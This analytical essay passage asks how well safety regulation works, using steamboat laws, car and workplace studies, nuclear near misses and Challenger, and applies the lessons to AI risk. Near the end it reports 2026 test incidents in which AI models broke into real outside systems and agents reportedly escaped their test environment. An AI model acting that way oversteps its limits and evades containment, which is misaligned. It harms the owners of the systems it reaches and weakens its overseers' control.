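The American steamboat laws suit these methods because Congress tried three times to solve the same problem. Lindsey describes what each law required. The casualty figures are approximate and come from Louis Hunter's *Steamboats on the Western Rivers* (1949) and John G. Burke's article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966).

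| Law | Main requirements | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1838 | Inspectors whom local judges appointed had to certify hulls and boilers, but the law set no tests; boats had to carry "suitable" lifeboats | About 70 explosions killed about 625 people from 1841 to 1848 |
| 1852 | Approved boiler materials, pressure tests and pressure limits; licences for pilots and engineers; set numbers of lifeboats and life preservers | On the western rivers, explosions killed about 220 people from 1854 to 1858, against about 1,150 from 1848 to 1852 |
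| 1871 | A national Steamboat Inspection Service; licences for captains and mates too; limits on passenger numbers | The framework lasted, and the Coast Guard later took over its duties |

The 1838 law followed the explosion of the *Moselle* at Cincinnati, which killed about 150 people. Lindsey thinks the law was too vague to work, because each inspector decided alone what "safe" meant and few people who understood boilers were independent of the boatbuilders. The wreck of the *Henry Clay* in 1852 fits this explanation. The boat carried about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and Lindsey infers that some inspector had passed it. At least seventy people died. But a fire destroyed the boat, not an explosion as Lindsey says, so the case is evidence about lifeboats rather than boilers.

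It is harder to say whether the law failed to make boilers safer. The commissioner of patents estimated that explosions killed 2,563 people between 1816 and 1848. If Burke's figure of 625 deaths for 1841 to 1848 is comparable, explosions killed about 78 people a year both in those eight years and in the 25 years before. The fleet was much larger in the 1840s, so the risk on each boat had probably fallen. Comparing yearly deaths understates the law's effect because there were very few boats for much of the earlier period, which lowers its average. But crediting the law with the lower risk may overstate its effect, since builders may have been learning to make better boilers without it.

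In 1851 Alfred Guthrie, an engineer from Chicago, inspected about 200 steamboats at his own expense to find out why they exploded, and Senator John Davis drew on his findings for the bill that became the second law. Congress passed it 33 days after the *Henry Clay* burned, which Lindsey takes as a sign of haste. The disaster may have hurried the vote, but it does not explain the contents of the law.

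Lindsey writes that the industry "undoubtedly" became safer after 1852 but that accidents continued. The source for those later accidents is a book by Southworth Howland published in 1846, before those accidents happened. Hunter's figures are better evidence. They show that deaths from explosions fell by about four-fifths, which supports the claim that the industry became safer more strongly than the claim that accidents continued.

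How much of the fall in deaths can be credited to the law depends partly on the starting point. Congress acted because the years just before the law were unusually deadly, and such periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even without a new law. Measured against the 78 deaths a year of the 1840s, the later average of about 45 is a fall of roughly two-fifths. Even that overstates the improvement, because the first figure covers the whole country and the second only the western rivers. A drop in traffic is a less likely explanation, as the western fleet was about as large in the mid-1850s as in 1850. Better engineering knowledge could also explain some of the fall, but the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had investigated boiler explosions for the government in the 1830s, and its findings had been available for about fifteen years without ending the explosions. The 1852 law may have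 worked by making owners apply what engineers already knew.

The law exempted ferries and tugs, so comparing them with passenger boats is another test of the effect of inspection. If their boilers became safer at the same rate as passenger boats' boilers, something other than inspection was probably responsible. If only the passenger boats' boilers became safer, the case for inspection would be much stronger.

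Then in April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. More than 1,700 died. One disaster on this scale can change whether a law seems to have worked. Suppose other explosions continued to kill 45 people a year from 1854 to 1865. Including the *Sultana* raises the average to about 187 a year, not far below the average of 230 in the years just before the law.

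Lindsey blames the disaster on scattered enforcement and corruption, which let the boat sail with a badly patched boiler and far too many passengers. There is good evidence for both faults, but it doesn't show that a central agency would have prevented the disaster. The passengers were soldiers travelling at the end of a war under army contracts that rewarded overloading. A civilian inspector would have had to overrule the army officers who put the men on board.

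### Does regulation succeed "only when" it is central, expert and adaptable?

Lindsey concludes from these laws, the food and drug laws of 1906 and Britain's Red Flag Acts, that regulation of new technologies will "succeed only when" it has technical expertise, centralized oversight and ways to adapt. Read literally, this means that regulation lacking even one of the three has never succeeded and never will. Half a dozen laws cannot establish that, but a single law that succeeded without one of the three would refute it.

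Building codes are such a success according to Bommasani and colleagues, who praise them for balancing safety and economic output. American states and cities adopt and enforce their own codes, and there is no national building inspectorate. The 1852 law is a less clear counterexample. It cut deaths without the agency that Congress created in 1871, but it already had nine supervising inspectors. The president appointed them, and they met to agree on common rules.

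The answer also depends on what "succeed" means. If a law succeeds when fewer people die, the 1852 law probably succeeded, despite the weaknesses Lindsey finds in it. If it succeeds only when it prevents major disasters, the 1871 law failed too. In June 1904 the steamboat *General Slocum* caught fire in New York and about 1,000 people died. The Steamboat Inspection Service had passed the boat a few weeks earlier, though many of its life preservers were rotten. Lindsey counts the 1871 law as a success on the grounds that steamboat safety never needed "massive reform" again. That standard fits the pattern best, but it measures how long a framework lasted rather than how many lives it saved.

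Lindsey's evidence would support the more modest claim that expertise and central supervision often help. Under the 1838 law, one inspector could accept what another would reject. Replacing "suitable" with a number removed that weakness, and a central service could make inspectors in different ports apply the number in the same way. This mechanism is plausible, but it is not a reason to think that expertise and central supervision are always necessary, still less that they are enough.

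### The Red Flag Acts

The British laws on road locomotives are the usual warning against regulating too much and too soon. The Locomotive Act of 1865 required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of three, and a person walking at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. It also lowered the speed limits set in 1861, from ten miles an hour to four in the country and from five to two in towns.

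Lindsey calls the result a "spectacular regulatory miscalculation", another phrase that combines a description with a verdict. Parliament had reasons for the law. Steam traction engines weighed up to fourteen tons, one member described machines nine feet wide on twelve-foot roads, and fatal accidents had already happened. Railway companies and carriage operators also lobbied for limits because they feared the competition. The flag looks absurd mostly in hindsight, since hardly anyone in 1865 could have expected a light petrol car. The speed limit is easier to criticise without hindsight. A member named Ayrton argued in the debate that ten miles an hour would be better than two in London, because slow engines would obstruct traffic more.

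The more serious charge is that the acts held back the British car industry for three decades while France, Germany and the United States went ahead. Lindsey reports that commentators have said this and adds in a footnote that proving them right is "beyond the scope" of the note. One source for the claim is the parliamentary debate of 1865, which can show what people feared but not what later happened.

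The acts could have delayed petrol cars by about ten years, not thirty. Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler built their first petrol vehicles in Germany in the mid-1880s, and in 1896 Parliament freed light vehicles from the old rules and raised the speed limit to fourteen miles an hour. The flag had little to do with any delay, because an 1878 act had dropped it from the national rules, although someone still had to walk ahead of the vehicle.

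Ten years could still have mattered a great deal in a new industry. A speed limit of four miles an hour removes most of the reason to buy a car, so the law could plausibly have held back British carmakers. But the United States had no such national law, and its carmakers also trailed the French in the 1890s. Britain's dense railways and France's good main roads may explain part of the gap. To separate these causes, a historian could look for British inventors who said the law made them give up or move abroad.

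If the Red Flag Acts did hold the industry back, then the claim that strict early safety rules never do serious harm is false, but it doesn't follow that governments should wait. The fault Lindsey identifies is that the acts, written with more dangerous vehicles in mind, treated a one-ton car like a fourteen-ton engine. Parliament could have corrected this with a weight limit long before 1896. Lindsey finds the opposite fault in California's SB 1047, which would soon have exempted AI models as powerful as those it was written to cover. The bill covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and also cost more than $100 million. Analysts expected the cost of that much computation to fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029.

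## Measured effects of safety regulation

Half a dozen laws are too few to show how often safety regulation works. Studies of aircraft, cars and workplaces can draw on thousands or millions of cases. They still have to estimate what would have happened without the rule, and a study is usually only as reliable as its method for doing so. The crudest method is to compare the years before a rule with the years after it and assume that nothing else changed.

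### Airline accidents since 1959

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, use a trend of this kind to argue for regulating AI. They write that each departure in the United States or Canada in 1959 carried a 1 in 25,000 risk of a fatal crash, compared with 1 in 29 million in the United States or the European Union in recent years. They say that regulation contributed to this "over 1,000-fold improvement", citing the 1958 act that created the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 1980s guidance on assessing the safety of aircraft systems, and international protocols.

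The two figures measure different things. A 2014 study by the insurer Allianz, one of the paper's sources, puts the fatal accident rate at 40 per million departures in 1959 and about 0.1 per million recently, a 400-fold improvement. The figure of 1 in 29 million is a passenger's chance of dying on a flight, which is lower than the chance of a fatal accident because many fatal accidents have survivors. The 1959 rate is also an unusual starting point. It appears to come from a series that covers only jets, and 1959 was the first full year of American jet service, so the rate reflects a small number of flights in a new kind of aircraft.

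According to Allianz, the rate had dropped below 2 per million within ten years. It therefore improved 20-fold before the guidance of the 1980s existed, and took the next 45 years to improve another 20-fold. The FAA was operating throughout, so it may deserve credit for both improvements. But over the same decades pilots learned to fly jets, engines became more reliable, simulators improved crew training, and manufacturers faced the threat of lawsuits. Regulation almost certainly contributed, but the trend is as consistent with a contribution of 5 percent as with one of 95 percent.

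Some of these causes are also hard to separate. In the 1970s engineers developed an alarm that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground. After an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia in 1974, the FAA required the alarm on large airliners, but some airlines were already installing it. The rule's effect is limited to the alarms that airlines installed only because of it, and accident rates alone do not show how many there were.

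A change in the rules is a better test than a long trend. A large change came in 1978, when Congress began to phase out the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over US airline fares and routes. Critics feared that airlines competing on price would skimp on maintenance. The economist Alfred Kahn, who had chaired the board and championed the change, later reported that accident rates from 1979 to 1990 were 20 to 45 percent lower than in the six or twelve years before, depending on the measure.

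Congress deregulated airline prices and routes in 1978, but the FAA still certified aircraft, licensed pilots and inspected maintenance. The episode is therefore decent evidence that an industry can stay safe without price controls while a safety regulator oversees it, but it is no evidence about the effects of removing that regulator. Even the first conclusion needs some care, because accident rates had also been falling before 1978. The critics' worry also had some basis, since the economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, particularly the smaller ones.

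### Car safety standards and reckless driving

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineers' estimates of how well such devices protect people in a crash implied that annual road deaths would be 20 percent higher without them.

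The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the engineers had left out people's behaviour. Some buyers would have paid for safer cars without a law, and drivers who feel protected may take more risks, a response economists call offsetting behaviour. If the devices cut deaths by a sixth when driving stays the same, a fifth more crashes of the same severity would cancel the whole benefit.

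Peltzman fitted an equation to American road deaths from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young people. He then used it to estimate what the death rate would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the standards. The projected rate was about the same as the actual rate. Fewer car occupants died than the equation predicted, but more pedestrians died and there were more non-fatal accidents. In Chicago Booth's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit" from the regulation.

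Peltzman was more confident about regulation's overall effect on highway deaths than about the reason for it. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes his conclusion that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate", which he called the study's most certain result. A longer version of the work, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, makes a much weaker claim about the reason, describing the evidence as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

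The total was the weaker part of Peltzman's result. He had only nineteen years of data for an equation with six explanatory factors, and the years he projected were unusual because the baby boomers were starting to drive and motorcycles were becoming popular. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected that Peltzman had included deaths that had little to do with the new cars. After accounting for motorcycles and dropping some of Peltzman's stand-in measures, Robertson found that regulation had reduced deaths and had no effect on pedestrian deaths.

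Other economists re-ran the analysis in the 1980s. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting, but much less than the protection the devices gave. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Both papers support Robertson's conclusion that the standards saved lives. But a few reasonable changes to the model can turn no effect into a large one, so no single estimate of this type deserves much trust.

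National totals also cannot show whether the people who got safer cars were the ones who drove worse. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most earlier tests had found that riskier driving offset some of the safety gains, but had used aggregate data. They studied individual drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggests that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. Peltzman may therefore have been close to right about these two devices. However, Evans (2004), in *The dramatic failure of US safety policy*, estimated that airbags lowered the risk of death by 10 percent for 47 percent of road users in 2003, and so cut total deaths by almost 5 percent.

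The evidence for seat belts is stronger. The usual crash data cover only crashes in which somebody died, so they leave out crashes in which a belt saved the only person at risk. To correct for this bias, Steven Levitt and Jack Porter looked in 2001 only at crashes in which someone in another vehicle had died. They estimated that a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by about 60 percent.

The effect of seat belt laws has to be measured separately from the effect of the belts themselves. Christopher Carpenter and Mark Stehr (2008) used more than 20 changes in state belt laws between 1991 and 2005 to compare teenagers in states that changed their laws with teenagers in states that did not. The laws reduced teenage road deaths by about 8 percent. Because this figure covers all teenage road deaths rather than deaths per crash, it includes any teenagers killed by their own extra recklessness.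 It would miss some of the harm to other people, such as older pedestrians.

The largest estimates come from a 2015 report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in which Charles Kahane calculated that car safety technologies saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Seat belts accounted for more than half of these. He calculated that the technologies saved 27,621 lives in 2012 alone, a year when about 34,000 people died on American roads. Kahane estimated how much each device lowers the risk of death, then worked out how many more people would have died in the same crashes without it.

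The calculation assumes that people would have driven the same way, and had the same crashes, in less safe cars. It also counts devices that manufacturers installed before any standard required them. The total is a reasonable estimate of the technologies' effect in those crashes, but it probably overstates the effect of the rules.

The claim that riskier driving completely offsets the benefit of seat belts now looks wrong, though some offsetting is plausible. Offsetting also changes who gets hurt. If a rule saved 100 drivers but led to 100 more pedestrian deaths, the death rate would stay the same, but few people would call the outcome neutral.

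### Workplace inspections chosen at random

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1 percent of them (Conversable Economist, *Improving Regulatory Targeting*, 2024). The economist David Levine explained to a committee of Congress why comparing inspected workplaces with the rest fails to measure the effect of inspections (*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, 2012). Inspectors often go where there has just been an accident, so inspected workplaces have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not anyone visits, and this makes inspections look helpful.

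Inspectors also often make a company keep fuller injury logs, so recorded injuries can rise while real ones fall. Injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for bad record-keeping.

Levine gives a further example, OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, that applies to voluntary safety schemes in general. Members have injury rates far below their industry averages, but a below-average rate is a condition of joining and staying in. Suppose that 100 average companies adopt the programme's methods and the methods have no effect on injuries. Two years later some companies will have had fewer injuries by luck, and only they can join. Their records will then show a fall from average to below average that the programme did not cause.

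From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. In the study that the testimony describes, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not picked. Each comparison workplace was in the same industry and part of the state as its match, and had a similar number of employees. The researchers used workers' compensation claims to avoid the problem with injury logs.

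Injuries fell 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces than at the others, and injury costs fell 26 percent more. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence intervals, converted from the abstract's logarithmic scale, are about 2 to 16 percent for injuries and 8 to 40 percent for costs.

The title's "no detectable job loss" is also a weaker claim than "no job loss". Employment at the inspected companies grew by an estimated 2.7 percent relative to the comparison group, with an interval from −0.5 to 5.8 percent, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The estimate for sales was 0.2 percent, with an interval from −8.4 to 8.8 percent, so the study could not rule out an 8 percent fall, which a small company would notice. Similar shares of companies had gone out of business by 2006, 4.4 percent of those inspected and 5.6 percent of the others.

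Levine told Congress that the study was a randomised trial, the "gold standard" for evaluation. The Department of Labor's reviewers disagreed and rated the evidence as moderate. The agency had chosen workplaces at random, but the researchers did not have the list it chose from, so they had to build a comparison group by matching. That group might include workplaces that the agency had picked but not inspected. The reviewers still thought that inspections caused at least part of the fall in injuries, because the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand.

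Levine also estimated that each inspection saved society very roughly $230,000 over five years. This assumes that all the costs of injuries fell by 26 percent, as compensation costs did. If they fell by 9.4 percent, as the number of injuries did, the saving would be about $85,000. Both figures are far more than the roughly $3,400 that a comparable federal inspection cost OSHA, but neither subtracts what companies spent fixing the hazards.

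### A larger trial with a smaller effect

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme for which they did have the lists. OSHA ranked workplaces by their injury rates. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number it could visit, and a computer chose that many at random. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that paid for the work, reports results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010.

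In the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, the workplaces the computer chose had 3 percent fewer injuries that kept someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three. About a fifth of these workplaces were never inspected. For those that were, the estimated reduction was 4 percent. If inspections had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.07), slightly above the usual 5 percent cutoff. The trial found no significant effect on the workplaces' sales, jobs or survival.

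The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. Part of the difference probably comes from how the paper treats the comparison group. OSHA kept returning to these lists, and within four years it had inspected 28 percent of the workplaces it had not initially chosen and 78 percent of those it had, according to the paper's appendix. The lottery therefore raised the chance of an inspection by only 50 percentage points, so a 3 percent difference between the groups implies an effect of about 6 percent per inspection. Other choices, such as the longer period, may account for the rest.

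On a cautious reading, inspections of dangerous American workplaces probably prevent between 3 and 10 percent of injuries. Quoting only one of these numbers could be misleading.

 The federal trial relied on injuries that companies reported themselves, and an inspection could make a company report more of them or fewer.

Reviews of the wider literature support the same conclusion but add little certainty. Levine lists eight earlier studies, none of which used random selection. Five found that at least some inspections were associated with fewer injuries, and three older ones found no relation. A 2013 Cochrane review by Mischke and colleagues covered 23 studies of enforcement and concluded that inspections reduce injuries in the long term but not the short term, though the evidence was of low quality. Tompa and colleagues found in a 2016 review strong evidence that inspections with penalties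 reduce injuries and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties do not. But inspectors impose penalties where they find hazards, not at random, so workplaces that are fined also have more to fix.

How an agency enforces its rules seems to matter a good deal. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by choosing the workplaces where inspections would avert the most injuries. Choosing those with the highest predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

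The cost to employers varies too. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) compared workplaces that OSHA fined after surprise inspections with similar ones it inspected but did not fine. Employment rose by about 5 percent where fines were below $100 per worker, but where fines were higher, employment fell by about 1 percent and the chance of closure rose by 70 percent. Watson suggests that some fixes pay for themselves, such as laundering clothes contaminated with lead, while others need expensive ventilation. Another possible explanation for the closures is that badly run workplaces get large fines and would have closed more often anyway. Matching can only partly rule this out. An average effect of zero on jobs, as in the California study, could combine gains at some companies with losses at others.

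### Deaths from closing German nuclear plants

A safety measure can also reduce one danger and increase another. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, Germany shut down eight of its seventeen reactors almost immediately and closed two more by the end of 2017. The working paper *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) estimates how the closures affected electricity, pollution and health.

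Researchers trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, fuel prices, weather and power plant output, then used it to predict what each plant would have generated with and without the nuclear plant closures. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of that, imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and most of the rest came from lignite, a dirtier kind of coal. The researchers calculated the pollution from the extra fuel burned and used earlier health research to estimate that it caused more than 1,100 additional deaths a year.

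Nobody observed these deaths individually. Coal smoke slightly raises the risk of death for millions of people, and doctors cannot tell which patients would have lived without it. The total depends on the assumptions, as does the cost:

| Assumption | Cost of extra deaths per year | Net cost of the phase-out per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | $8.7 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Pollution estimated from monitors near the plants | $4.3 billion | about $7.8 billion |
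| The phase-out also sped up investment in renewables | $7.6 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Each death costs $3 million instead of $7.9 million | $3.3 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Nuclear accidents and waste cost ten times as much | $8.7 billion | about $10.4 billion |

The estimate from pollution monitors implies about 540 deaths a year, half the main figure. It is probably too low, because it counts only people who live within 20 kilometres of a plant, and smoke travels further. The 2022 journal version by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha puts the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. The $12 billion figure comes from the older draft. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains that the journal version uses data up to 2019. WePlanet, a campaign group, gives a total of 24,000 deaths in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), or about 1,600 a year if the total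 covers the fifteen years since 2011.

The phase-out also lowered the risk of a nuclear accident. In the working paper, the researchers asked how likely a disaster on the scale of Fukushima would have to be for the phase-out to break even. They put the cost of the phase-out at $250 billion over 21 years and the cost of such a disaster at up to $750 billion, so the chance would have to be about one in three. An estimate they cite for the world's reactors implies a chance below 1 percent for Germany's share of them. Estimates of rare accidents are much less reliable than records of coal plants, but this one would have to be too low by a factor of more than thirty for the phase-out to break even.

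The study is strong evidence that closing these reactors did more harm than good by the usual cost-benefit methods. But because Germany closed the plants instead of making them safer, the study is not evidence that strict reactor safety rules cause deaths. The deaths also depended on what replaced the reactors, so the result would have been different if the government had closed coal plants first or had built enough wind and solar power to replace the reactors. Some people might accept hundreds of scattered deaths a year to avoid a small chance of having to abandon a whole region. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out, though many may not have known about the deaths.

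### One more inspection or a whole system of rules

Nobody can average these results into a figure for how well regulation works, because each study measured a different change. The inspection studies estimate the effect of one more visit to a workplace where the employer already had to follow the rules and knew an inspector might come. If that possibility makes every employer more careful, uninspected workplaces are safer too, and the comparison leaves out this benefit. It also leaves out the cost of rules that companies follow without a visit, as Levine acknowledges. The boiler argument is for creating an inspectorate in an industry that has none, and the effect of doing so could be much larger or smaller than 9 percent.

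In these studies, seat-belt laws and workplace inspections prevented deaths or injuries, so safety rules can work, and people's behavior does not always cancel out the benefit. The benefit varied with the device, the workplaces inspected and, in Germany, the fuel that replaced the banned one.

The best evidence concerns harms that are common and fairly small, because a trial needs many of them. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent fall in injuries, researchers need roughly 1,500 injuries in the comparison group, even if injuries occur independently of one another. Dangerous workplaces produce that many within a few years. If a technology causes one disaster every ten years, the same test would take about 15,000 years. Even detecting the effect of a rule that halved disasters would require about 50 of them in the comparison group, which would take 500 years.

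## What a record without disaster does not show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no AI system has caused a catastrophe in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. Neither record shows by itself that the danger is under control. The study of workplace inspections had thousands of injuries to compare. Here there are no disasters to compare, so the main evidence is how long each period without one has lasted.

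### The rule of three

Suppose that a disaster has the same chance, p, of happening each year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of n years without a disaster is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set an upper limit on p at the value for which a record with no disasters would occur only 5 percent of the time, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For long records this limit is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

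| Clean record | n | Limit by the rule of three | Exact limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years without nuclear war since 1945 | 81 | 3.7% a year | 3.6% a year |
| Space shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster | 24 | 12.5% a flight | 11.7% a flight |
| Years without an AI catastrophe since ChatGPT | 4 | 75% a year | 53% a year |

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war do not rule out a yearly risk of 3.6 percent, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not within the next 19 years. They also do not rule out a yearly risk of one in a million, so these limits are not estimates of the actual risk.

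A clean record is still evidence. Someone might at first think the yearly risk of war is equally likely to be 1 percent or 10 percent. After 81 clean years, they should be more than 99.9 percent sure it is 1 percent, because a 10 percent risk would almost certainly have led to a war by then. After four clean years, they should be only 59 percent sure.

Counting in smaller units does not make a short record stronger. A company could say that people have had a billion conversations with its model without a disaster, so the risk is at most about three in a billion per conversation. But if people have another billion next year, that limit allows an average of about three disasters.

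### When the risk changes

The formula assumes a constant risk, which is a bad assumption for AI. The chatbots of 2022 mostly wrote text, while the agents of 2026 can work for hours and break into computer systems. If the rate of disasters doubles every year, then after four years without one, the upper limit on the chance of a disaster in the fifth is 96 percent. If the rate halves every year, the limit is about 10 percent. The four years without a disaster do not show which trend is real.

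The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Copies of an AI model share the same flaws, so a million copies that behave well on ordinary requests might all fail on the same unusual one. The risk of nuclear war also varies over time. October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, was probably more dangerous than many whole years, so 81 is a crude count of the trials.

### Nuclear near misses

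A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of the American nuclear forces for near misses. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. A wiring error at Volk Field in Wisconsin caused the alarm there to sound the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, but an officer drove onto the runway and signalled to them to stop.

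In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Sunlight on clouds had apparently set off the alarm.

The safeguards arguably worked in both cases. The officer at Volk Field checked with Duluth before the fighters left, and Petrov had no power to launch anything. His superiors and then the Soviet leaders would have had to believe the warning too. According to Sagan, though, safeguards can cause accidents as well as prevent them. The fence alarm was itself a safety measure, and without it the pilots would not have been called out.

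Benoît Pelopidas, another political scientist, argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that some escapes from disaster did not depend on the procedures for controlling nuclear weapons, and that people who credit the procedures become too confident about handling the next crisis. If he is right, the 81-year record is partly due to luck.

It is hard to say how large a part luck played. Suppose there were ten serious near misses, each with a 10 percent chance of turning into a war. The chance of getting through all ten was then about 35 percent, and the world was lucky. If each had a 1 percent chance, the chance of getting through all ten was about 90 percent, and peace was the likely outcome. A list of near misses, however long, does not include those percentages, so historians have to estimate them by asking how many other people or machines would also have had to fail for a war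 to start.

### *Challenger* and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal it. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The original design did not allow for any such damage, but each safe return made it look more acceptable.

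In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for a process in which people break a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and the breach gradually becomes the new norm. In her account, the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe. She rejected the usual story that they knowingly risked lives.

On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued for a delay because the forecast was below freezing. Managers overruled them. The managers had looked at the flights with O-ring damage and seen no clear link to temperature, but they had not compared them with the undamaged flights. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster later made that comparison and found damage on 3 of the 20 flights with joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four of the colder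 ones. *Challenger* launched in weather about 15 degrees Fahrenheit colder than on any previous flight, so none of the 24 earlier successes had tested the joints in such cold.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Under the rule of three, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure. The shuttles had flown 135 times when the program ended in 2011, and two were lost with their crews.

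In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They think each generation of models released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, even though the next is more capable. They see the same reversal in AI that happened at NASA, where engineers ended up having to prove that a launch was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe. They recommend treating past releases as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring new safety evidence for each generation. That advice is sound even if the rest of their argument fails, because a new model may have different risks from the old one.

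The claim that AI companies are drifting towards disaster is harder to support. The paper's three cases are *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, all of which ended badly. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that these cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same drift in every industry it examined, including healthcare and rail. If nearly every organisation that does dangerous work drifts like this, the drift does little to help predict which ones will have a disaster.

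They concede, too, that full evidence of normalization exists only after a failure, and that what they see at AI companies could be ordinary learning. To tell the two apart, they propose that a company that is learning should revise its safety policy when it gets new safety information, while one that is normalizing deviance should loosen its policy in response to competitors. OpenAI's 2025 clause about relaxing some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model looks more like normalization. A single clause doesn't establish a pattern, but anyone can check the published revisions for more.

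### The AI test incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. The Hugging Face hack in July was similar. According to Barkett and colleagues, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment during an evaluation.

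These incidents were accidents in one respect, because breaking into a stranger's computer is already a harm. They were also plausibly near misses for serious damage to a business or a public service, because the barrier between the models and the outside world had failed. The damage then depended partly on which systems the models happened to reach and what the test required them to do.

It is much less clear that these incidents were near misses for a catastrophe. The models' task was to complete a test, and many other things would have had to go wrong before large numbers of people died. Petrov's false alarm was a much closer call, since a nuclear war could have started if only a few more people had mistaken the alarm for a real attack.

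When something goes wrong at a reactor, analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate the chance that the fault would have led to core damage, given what had already failed. They call the event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. They can estimate this because engineers have mapped the sequences of pump, valve and power failures that end in a damaged core. Nobody has comparably mapped the steps from an AI break-in to a catastrophe, so people can reasonably disagree about how alarming the 2026 incidents are.

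The incidents do disprove one reassuring claim, that developers could be relied on to keep models away from real systems during testing. But as with workplace injury logs, a company that looks for and publishes such incidents will appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

### The year 2000 bug

Sometimes a disaster is missing from the record because people prevented it. A precaution that works removes the evidence that it was needed, which is called the preparedness paradox. In the early decades of computing, programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, and as a result many programs would have read the year 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing these errors. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the problem had been a hoax.

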